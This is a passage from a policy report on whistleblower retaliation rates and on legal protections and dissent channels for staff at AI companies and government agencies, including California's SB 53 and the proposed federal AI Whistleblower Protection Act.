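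In 2010, 44 per cent of the identified employees said that nothing had happened to them, and 7 per cent said that management had given them credit. The figures for 1980 were higher, at 55 per cent and about 11 per cent, according to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984).

Most of the punishments reported in 2010 fell short of dismissal. Among people who reported a reprisal or threat, 64 per cent said that colleagues or managers had shunned them, 54 per cent reported verbal harassment or intimidation, and 50 per cent reported a poor appraisal. Nine per cent said they had been fired. MSPB found that figure odd, because people who had lost their jobs would not have been in the sample unless they had returned to government work.

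A different question produces much lower rates. In 2010, 2016 and 2021, MSPB asked staff whether, in the past two years, they had seen or experienced an official taking or threatening a personnel action, such as a demotion, against an employee for disclosing wrongdoing. *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that 8.1 per cent said yes in 2010, 14.3 per cent in 2016 and 6.5 per cent in 2021. MSPB suspects that the pandemic affected the 2021 figure, since people working from home have fewer chances to see how managers treat their colleagues.

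### Private employers

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American non-profit, runs the Global Business Ethics Survey. The 2023 edition covered more than 70,000 employees in 42 countries. According to Jaeger, a writer on corporate compliance, 46 per cent of those who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, the same proportion as in 2020. The survey's global figures are medians of the 42 countries, so a small country counts as much as a large one (ECI, 2023).

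American results have varied widely. ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* gives a retaliation rate of 44 per cent among American employees who reported misconduct, based on a December 2017 survey of more than 5,000 employees. The rate in 2013 was 22 per cent. Managers may have become more vindictive, but the increase could also reflect who answered or what they were willing to call retaliation. The most recent American report, which ECI (2025) announced in January, found that employees were less likely to perceive retaliation than in 2020 and that those who saw misconduct were less likely to report it.

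### Why the rates differ

| Source | People counted | What they described | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFO, on Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed a large fraud | Dismissal, forced resignation or changed duties | 82% |
| Jaeger, on the 2023 global survey | Employees who had reported misconduct | Retaliation as they perceived it | 46% |
| MSPB, 2010 | Federal staff identified as the source of a report | Reprisal or threat by management, past 12 months | 36% |
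| MSPB, 2010 | Federal staff in general | Personnel action or threat against anyone, past two years | 8% |

Much of the variation comes from which group the rate is calculated over. In the 2010 federal survey, about 3 per cent of all respondents had reported something and been identified, and a little over a third of those described a reprisal or threat. That is about 1 per cent of all respondents, or some 400 people. The 8 per cent figure is higher because it includes witnesses, so several people could describe the same incident. A newspaper could accurately report a third, 1 per cent or 8 per cent from the same survey, and each would give readers a very different impression.

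The surveys also define retaliation differently. ECI's *State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) counts anything employees perceived as retaliation after they reported misconduct. That could include being shunned by colleagues, which is not a personnel action under federal law.

All these rates depend on employees' beliefs about their managers' motives. Someone who receives a poor appraisal after making a report may blame the report when the real cause was her work. Managers may also quietly pass over an employee for promotion because she made a report, and she may never suspect the connection. MSPB suggests that some perceived retaliation arises because managers explain their decisions badly.

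A survey of current staff misses many of the people who suffered most. MSPB drew the sample for its 2021 survey from agencies' lists of employees, and 33,139 of the 99,998 people selected responded (*2021 Merit Principles Survey Design and Methodology*, 2025). Each invitation contained a link unique to the recipient, so a frightened employee might not have trusted MSPB's promise of confidentiality. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, avoids some of these problems by tracing up to 1,168 whistleblowers through lawsuits, a professional networking site and background checks. However, everyone in that sample had sued a company for defrauding the government, which few employees with a concern ever do.

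The rate of retaliation can fall because more employees are afraid to report misconduct. Suppose 100 employees see misconduct, 50 report it and managers punish 20 of them, a rate of 40 per cent. The next year, 15 of the people whom managers would have punished keep quiet out of fear. Now 35 employees report misconduct and managers punish five, so the rate has fallen by almost two-thirds, to 14 per cent. ECI's finding that both retaliation and reporting had declined is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

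### When losing a job costs less

Economists can test whether fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet, without asking them about their motives. They need an event that reduces the financial loss from dismissal for some employees more than for others, and that is unrelated to conditions at their workplaces. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment insurance benefits. American states set these benefits at different levels and raise them at different times, which creates a natural experiment, a comparison that resembles an experiment but that no researcher arranged.

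They measured how many safety complaints employees at each workplace filed with the regulator. If fear of losing their income had been stopping people from complaining, complaints should rise when benefits become more generous. In an invented example, complaints rise from 100 to 115 a year in states that increase benefits and from 100 to 105 in states that do not. Something that affected the whole country probably explains five of the 15 extra complaints in the first group, and the higher benefits could explain the other ten.

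Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that complaints rose. Violations and penalties rose too, so the extra complaints cannot all have been groundless. The effects were concentrated in firms with weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation is more likely, as one would expect if fear had been keeping people quiet.

The main threat to this conclusion is that states do not raise benefits at random. A state that raises benefits may also do other things that encourage workers to complain, or it may be responding to economic changes that make workplaces more dangerous. Either should also affect well-run firms, which makes these explanations less convincing. But badly run firms may have more hazards, so their staff may have more to complain about once anything encourages them to.

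The study is good evidence that the financial cost of losing a job suppresses some valid complaints, but it does not show how much of all silence comes from fear of that cost. A critic dismissed for leaking or otherwise mishandling secrets, rightly or wrongly, may also be denied unemployment benefits, because American states generally refuse them to people who lose their jobs through misconduct.

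### Fear, futility and the people who remain

Employees often say they keep quiet because reporting would achieve nothing. According to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, 69 per cent of staff who knew of misconduct in a 1983 federal survey had not reported it, most commonly because they thought nothing would be done. In 2010, the US Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) asked people what would affect their decision to report wrongdoing if they saw it the next day. Fifty-four per cent chose the belief that nothing would be done to stop it, and 37 per cent chose the fear of suspension, demotion or dismissal. The most common concern, at 74 per cent, was whether they had enough proof.

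Ethisphere's *When Retaliation Silences Speak-Up Culture* uses assessments of company culture and reaches the opposite conclusion. It reports that more than 85 per cent of employees say they would report misconduct, but fewer than half of those who see it do so, mainly because they fear retaliation. Ethisphere sells compliance services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. But the federal survey answers may understate fear, since it is easier to say that reporting is pointless than to admit being afraid. A person can also have both reasons for staying silent, and might risk her career if she expected her report to succeed.

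If futility matters this much, an employer can discourage objections without punishing anyone. The OpenAI executives who put their release schedule ahead of two employees' warnings could have discouraged colleagues who heard about it from objecting, even if both employees kept their jobs.

The evidence that punishing one person silences colleagues is much weaker than you would expect from how often the claim is made. Whistleblowers Blog's *Growing number of federal employees report an increase in discrimination* quotes MSPB as saying people are less likely to believe they can safely disclose wrongdoing if they think they have seen others suffer for it. This is plausible, but MSPB's surveys did not follow the same people before and after they saw a colleague punished.

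The closest federal data cover all prohibited personnel practices, including discrimination and favouritism in hiring as well as retaliation. In 2021, 64 per cent of staff who had neither seen nor experienced any of these practices were engaged in their work, by MSPB's measure. Among those who had only seen one happen to others, 33 per cent were engaged, and they were also more likely to want to leave. Witnesses may choose to leave rather than speak up, or "exit" over "voice" in Hirschman's terms. But bad management could cause both the mistreatment and the low morale, and disaffected employees may be more likely to perceive mistreatment around them.

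A fall in complaints after a dismissal would be hard to interpret. Suppose a team makes ten complaints a year, three of them from one engineer. If she is dismissed and her colleagues behave exactly as before, the total falls to seven. Only a fall below seven would suggest a chilling effect, and that could also mean managers had fixed some of the problems. A sound study would count the remaining colleagues' complaints before and after the dismissal, and compare the change with that in a similar team where nobody was dismissed.

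The unemployment insurance study supports part of the theory by showing that employees respond to punishment they expect, not only to punishment they have already suffered. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* examines fear of immigration enforcement instead, and concludes that deterring workers' complaints makes workplaces less safe. Neither study isolates the effect of seeing a colleague dismissed. Asch and Milgram came closer to doing so in laboratory experiments, but their participants' careers were not at stake.

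### Staff at AI companies

No sound survey shows how many AI company employees know about their employer's reporting channels, trust them or have suffered for using them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit organisation, is trying to find out through a survey it designed with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover whether staff know of concerns that someone could raise, what stops people from speaking up, how companies assess concerns and which channels are available. The survey was still open in June 2026, and AIWI does not appear to have published any results.

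It will be difficult to get a reliable rate from the survey. Participants are volunteers, and people with a grievance may be more willing to take part. Every question is optional, including which company they work for, and the more anonymous a survey is, the harder it is to prove that respondents work where they say they do. AIWI checks that they are genuine through its recruitment methods and trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer. It promises to collect no metadata (information about how someone used the site), but the same page says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey, a contradiction that a cautious employee might notice.

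*Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an earlier online appeal that cites interviews, says that many current and former insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One interviewee said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which resembles what federal employees described in 2010. The appeal does not say how many people its authors interviewed or how they chose them, so it shows that such worries exist but not how common they are.

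### From ordinary workplaces to secret projects

If asked whether they had seen any wrongdoing, most workers at Oak Ridge would have said no, and an observer could have mistaken their ignorance for evidence that nothing was wrong. The surveys also ask about illegality, waste and danger, whereas many objections in secret projects concern lawful decisions. For example, a Chicago physicist who opposed bombing a city without warning might have had no misconduct to report.

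Compartmentalisation probably makes reporting a problem harder than in an ordinary office. Federal staff already worried most about having proof, and need-to-know rules can keep that proof in a compartment they can't access. Staying anonymous is also harder, because so few people know any one fact. In 2010, 43 per cent of federal employees who made a report were identified. Of those, 36 per cent described a reprisal or threat, which is about 15 per cent of everyone who reported. If managers identified everyone who reported, and reprisals or threats followed at the same rate, the overall figure would rise to 36 per cent.

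The federal surveys include the Departments of Defense and Energy, where many people handle secrets, but their headline rates combine these people with staff in other jobs, such as processing pensions. The surveys exclude contractors' staff, who did most of the work on the Manhattan Project. The 2010 list of punishments had no separate entry for losing a security clearance. Secrecy agreements may add to employees' uncertainty. In 2021, only 43 per cent of federal staff who had recently been asked to sign one recalled that it included the legally required statement that they kept their right to blow the whistle.

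Most AI researchers can find another well-paid job, so a few hundred dollars a week in unemployment benefits would hardly affect their decision to report. But according to Transformer, most OpenAI staff can be dismissed at will and could lose lucrative future payouts. Protecting those payouts might encourage reporting, as higher unemployment benefits did for other workers.

Events at OpenAI in 2024 roughly parallel the unemployment insurance study. Less than two weeks after the company began releasing former employees from non-disparagement agreements that had put their equity at risk, 11 of its current and former staff signed the open letter calling for a right to warn. The timing fits the idea that people speak more freely when they risk less by doing so. But there was no comparison group, and the publicity that made OpenAI drop the agreements had also given its critics an audience.

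## Whistleblower law and internal dissent channels

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company in California finds that its monitoring system misses a fifth of the harmful actions a new model takes in tests. She warns her manager, who keeps to the release date. Three weeks later she deletes the details of the model's design from her report and gives the rest to an outside assessor, whom the company had invited in to examine a different subject. The company dismisses her for mishandling confidential information. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, describes OpenAI's dismissals that October in similar terms.

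Her legal protection depends on what she reported, who received it and what kind of worker she is. American law treats the warning to her manager and the document for the assessor as separate disclosures. It may well protect her for the warning but not for the document, which is the company's stated reason for dismissing her.

### California's two laws

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that they are disclosing a violation of a law or regulation. They can go to a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but this list does not include an outside assessor. The statute also lets employers act against employees who breach the confidentiality of trade secrets. The engineer could argue that her deletions left no trade secret in the document,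 but unpublished test results can be trade secrets too.

The statute allowed her to take her warning to her manager, but the warning had to concern a suspected violation of the law. No general law sets the share of harmful actions a monitoring system must catch, and the statute doesn't cover a danger that breaks no law, however serious. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) finds the same gap in most American protections for private employees, though New York is an exception among the states.

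SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, partly closes the gap by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks even when nobody has broken a specific law (coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S., 2025). The risk must be that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, so a fault likely to injure 30 people would not qualify. The law protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably meets that condition, but a colleague in sales who saw her results would not. Under the law, covered employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and other covered employees with authority to deal with the problem, so the assessor is not a permitted recipient here either.

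SB 53 protects reports that a developer has violated the law itself, as well as reports that meet the catastrophic threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues treat as the only route to protection. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the engineer's company promised effective monitoring in its framework, the failure she found may be a violation, and section 1102.5 would then protect her warning too. Staff at companies whose frameworks promise less have fewer violations to report.

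### Trade secrets, securities and the EU

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity from trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also disclose the secret in a lawsuit if they file it under seal. The immunity covers secrets that reach an official "indirectly", so the engineer might argue that she expected the assessor to pass her document on. That argument would be difficult to make if she gave it to the assessor only for a technical opinion. Even if she succeeded, the immunity would not protect her from dismissal.

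The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting its staff about a possible violation of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had warned witnesses in internal investigations that they could lose their jobs for discussing the investigations without its lawyers' permission. The Commission knew of nobody whom the warning had stopped. The rule applies to both private and listed companies, but it would help the engineer only if she approached the Commission, for example because the company had told investors that its monitoring worked. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that staff of listed companies may also be protected by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law on corporate fraud, if their disclosure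 concerns securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of the Commission's rules.

A whistleblower would have a better case in an EU country such as France, because Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers reports of reasonable suspicions, and it treats conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. Because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, poor monitoring could be a breach in itself. The directive protects contractors' staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees.

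The directive lets people report inside the company or directly to an authority. They can go public if the authority fails to act in time or they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. An assessor is not normally a permitted recipient, but a company may appoint an outside body to run its internal reporting channel. If the engineer's company had appointed the assessor to do this, her report would have gone to a permitted recipient.

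| Rule | Subject she must report | Does the assessor count? | Workers covered | What must be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Suspected violation of law | No | Employees | Report contributed to dismissal; employer can show it would have acted anyway |
| California, SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or breach of SB 53 | No | Employees who deal with critical safety risks | Same |
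| Trade secret immunity | Suspected violation of law | Only as a route to an official | Employees and contractors | Confidential disclosure solely to report or investigate |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Possible securities violation | No | Anyone | Someone impeded contact with the SEC |
| EU directive and AI Act | Suspected breach of the Act | Only if it runs the reporting channel | Employees, contractors' staff and others | She reported and suffered harm; employer must justify its action |

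### Proving the reason for a dismissal

If the engineer's warning to her manager has legal protection and her disclosure to the assessor does not, the company will say that it dismissed her for the disclosure. Some laws, including the federal ban on retaliation for complaints of workplace discrimination, require "but for" causation, which means she would have to prove that she would probably have kept her job if she had not complained. Under California's two laws and Sarbanes-Oxley, she only has to show that her protected report was a "contributing factor" in her dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

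The Supreme Court considered the contributing-factor test in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank, had told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant his reports, which were supposed to be independent. UBS dismissed him soon afterwards. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court unanimously held that he did not, so an employer can break the law without hostility towards the person who reported if the report contributed to the dismissal.

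The contributing-factor test also has limits. In February 2025 the appeals court overturned the verdict in Murray's case again, because the judge had described a contributing factor as one that "tended to affect" the decision in any way. The court thought this definition made the connection too loose.

Evidence about comparable colleagues is most useful for deciding what the employer would have done anyway. Suppose that ten colleagues who had never complained also gave the assessor unapproved documents, and the company dismissed seven of them. Under a but-for test, the engineer would probably lose, because most people who did the same thing lost their jobs. Under the contributing-factor test, if she produced an email in which her manager called her a nuisance for complaining, the company would have to explain why three of the ten kept their jobs. Seven dismissals out of ten may not be clear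 and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her too. Under either test, the company would probably win if it had dismissed all ten, and the engineer would probably win if it had dismissed only one.

When judges review retaliation claims by federal employees, they expressly consider, among other things, how the agency treated similar employees who had not blown the whistle. Courts do not apply this comparison as a formula, since the documents and the jobs may differ.

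California also has a rebuttable presumption of retaliation under section 1102.5 if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report. The employee therefore does not have to prove a motive at the outset. The presumption would also cover any dismissal of someone who makes a protected report every month, so her case would depend on how well the employer rebutted it.

### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

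In May 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It follows a series of American laws for particular industries, which Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* traces back to protections for nuclear workers in 1978. Chris Coons, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that technology companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators and independent researchers do (Senator Coons's office, 2025).

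The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI. It would also protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers this the bill's most important feature, because the danger need not involve a breach of the law. The bill would also cover reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2023 memo about foreign spies was a report of this kind.

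Under the bill, a reasonable belief would be enough to protect a whistleblower. Belief-based protection led to more false reports in the experiment by Mechtenberg and her colleagues. But the bill is stricter than a rule protecting any sincere belief, because a judge or jury could find the belief unreasonable.

The engineer would be protected if she reported to a manager, a colleague with authority to act, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, but not if she reported to an assessor. She could therefore give her document to a legislator with no technical staff and be protected, but not to an expert who had signed a confidentiality agreement with her company.

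Under the bill, an employee who won would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could take away these rights or force her into private arbitration first. Before suing, she would have to complain to the Department of Labor under the procedure of an aviation law that allows 90 days for complaints. If courts applied that deadline, an employee who waited a year would lose her claim. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as allowing six years to file a claim, but that limit applies only to a lawsuit.

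### What happened to the bill

The Senate referred the bill to its committee on health, education, labour and pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. A year later, BillTrack50 still listed no further action. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

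In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. Rand Paul used an objection that month to block John Kennedy's bill requiring an emergency shutdown for advanced AI, saying that Congress should understand the technology better first (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills this way in September. Because one senator is enough to block a bill, an objection is weak evidence of what most senators think.

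Grassley's bill was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats had just won majorities in both houses. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken Californians' existing protection. The coalition letter from Transparency International U.S. warned that a federal law overriding state AI laws would remove SB 53's safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states from imposing risk transparency, audit and incident reporting duties on developers. According to a November summary by one of its sponsors, more protective state laws would stand. Even if Congress left SB 53's whistleblower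 clauses alone, removing the duty to follow a safety framework would leave staff with fewer violations to report.

### Proposed changes

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Grassley's bill to pass, but their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, contains the most detailed criticism of it. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require an engineer to show both that the danger was real enough and that the company had handled it badly. The company could argue that holding a meeting about her findings was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues would protect reports of the danger itself, as the law for federal employees does.

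The proposals would also extend the bill to cover breaches of state AI laws and protect people who refuse to carry out unlawful orders. Staff on visas can lose their right to stay in the United States when they lose their jobs, so the proposals would treat withdrawing a visa petition as retaliation. They would also forbid agreements that discourage reporting, as Rule 21F-17 does. The current draft makes such agreements unenforceable against a protected report, but employees may not know that.

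Gitau and colleagues' financial proposals respond to how AI companies pay people. In self-reported data they cite, median pay for engineers at Anthropic was about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. An engineer on that pay who spent a year out of work might receive double her lost salary but nothing for her equity. That would come to about $557,000, which would only replace what she had lost that year, and shares due in later years could be worth much more. The proposed amendment would count equity as pay. They also propose a fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue for each violation. This would deter large companies, but it could mean $200 million for one dismissal at a company with $20 billion in revenue.

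The proposals would protect assessor's staff who reported something they found at the company, but would not add assessors to the list of people who can receive an employee's report. The engineer would have to rely on another amendment, which would protect public disclosure when other channels had failed or were likely to be futile, or when the danger was serious and imminent. This would push her towards publishing a document she had wanted to show only to an expert.

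### Dissent channels in government

Most whistleblower laws do not cover objections to lawful decisions, but some government agencies let staff raise them internally. The State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, and diplomats can use it to send the department's leaders a message challenging foreign policy. The policy planning staff must arrange a substantive reply, and the department's rules forbid reprisals. A similar channel would have suited the Chicago petitioners of 1945.

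The channel delivers objections to people who can act on them, but it has seldom visibly changed policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats used it to call for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not order them. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul warned that the Afghan government could soon collapse, and it fell the following month. Officials said they had read the warning and taken it into account, but the public cannot easily judge this because the messages are confidential.

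The rules have not always protected dissenters. In April 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, sent a telegram in which his staff condemned their government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had him removed from the post. When about 1,000 diplomats signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can go".

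The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more technical procedures for its own staff. An employee who disagrees with a document can refuse to approve it and attach her reasons. She can challenge a settled position by filing a differing professional opinion. A panel that includes someone from her list of nominees reviews the opinion, and she can appeal the result. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used this procedure in 2013 to argue that the reactors should shut down until their operator showed they could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The Commission reviewed and rejected his argument, and the reactors kept running.

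Peck's case was heard and rejected, so he was not silenced. A panel with an independent member also has to give technical reasons for its decision, which is more than the OpenAI executives gave the two employees who warned them about monitoring. But some employees who had used these procedures said in the Commission's internal reviews that their appraisals or career prospects had suffered.

### Reporting policies at AI companies

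OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. Staff can report to managers, to the legal or human resources teams, or through an anonymous hotline. The policy forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith and recognises the right of staff to contact government agencies. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, and a route to the board for reports about the officer who oversees the policy. It also said that it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

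A company can rewrite its own dissent policy, and an employee may not be able to enforce it in court. SB 53 gives some of the promises in such policies legal force. Large developers must now provide an anonymous internal channel for the employees it covers, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Under that last requirement, OpenAI's directors would have learned of a warning like the one its executives received before the Hugging Face attack, although a quarterly summary could easily arrive too late.

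None of this gives staff a right to an independent technical review like the one Peck received, and there is little public evidence of how often staff use the channels or what happens when they do. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised annual summaries of the SB 53 reports his office has reviewed. These will show how many people went to the state but will leave out those who complained only to their employer.

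### Protecting secrets as well as people

Employers worry that thieves could use these laws to defend themselves. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI secrets, could not have used Grassley's bill. It protects only lawful reporting to the listed recipients, and copying files to a personal account for a foreign company is neither lawful nor reporting. A harder case is an employee who copies 5,000 files to find the ten that prove her point. The EU directive protects a disclosure if she reasonably believed it was necessary to reveal the breach, which would be easier to show for the ten than for the rest. It gives no immunity if obtaining the files was itself a crime. The American trade secret immunity likewise does not authorise unlawful access.

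Critics worry about the opposite danger, that an employer could prevent any report by marking the evidence confidential. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, had told a reporter that the government was cancelling marshals' overnight missions during a hijacking alert to save money. His agency dismissed him for disclosing sensitive security information. The law protecting federal whistleblowers excluded disclosures "specifically prohibited by law", but the Court held that the agency's own regulations did not count as law for this purpose. Otherwise, the agency could have used its regulations to decide which of its employees' warnings were protected.

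Letting staff report to cleared recipients is one way to meet both concerns. American intelligence officers can take classified complaints to an inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the intelligence committees of Congress. The people who receive these complaints can lawfully handle secrets. A law for AI companies could do the same by listing assessors who meet security standards and have signed confidentiality agreements. The engineer would then not need to know whether her document fell within the assessor's agreed scope, and her company could still punish her for sending it to a competitor.

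A small group of recipients would add little risk. In the simple leak model, if each person had a one in 1,000 chance of leaking each year, six assessors would add less than three percentage points to the chance of a leak over five years. The model leaves out hackers, who have already targeted METR. A government agency would also have to choose the recipients, since a company could leave out the assessors most likely to act on what they read.
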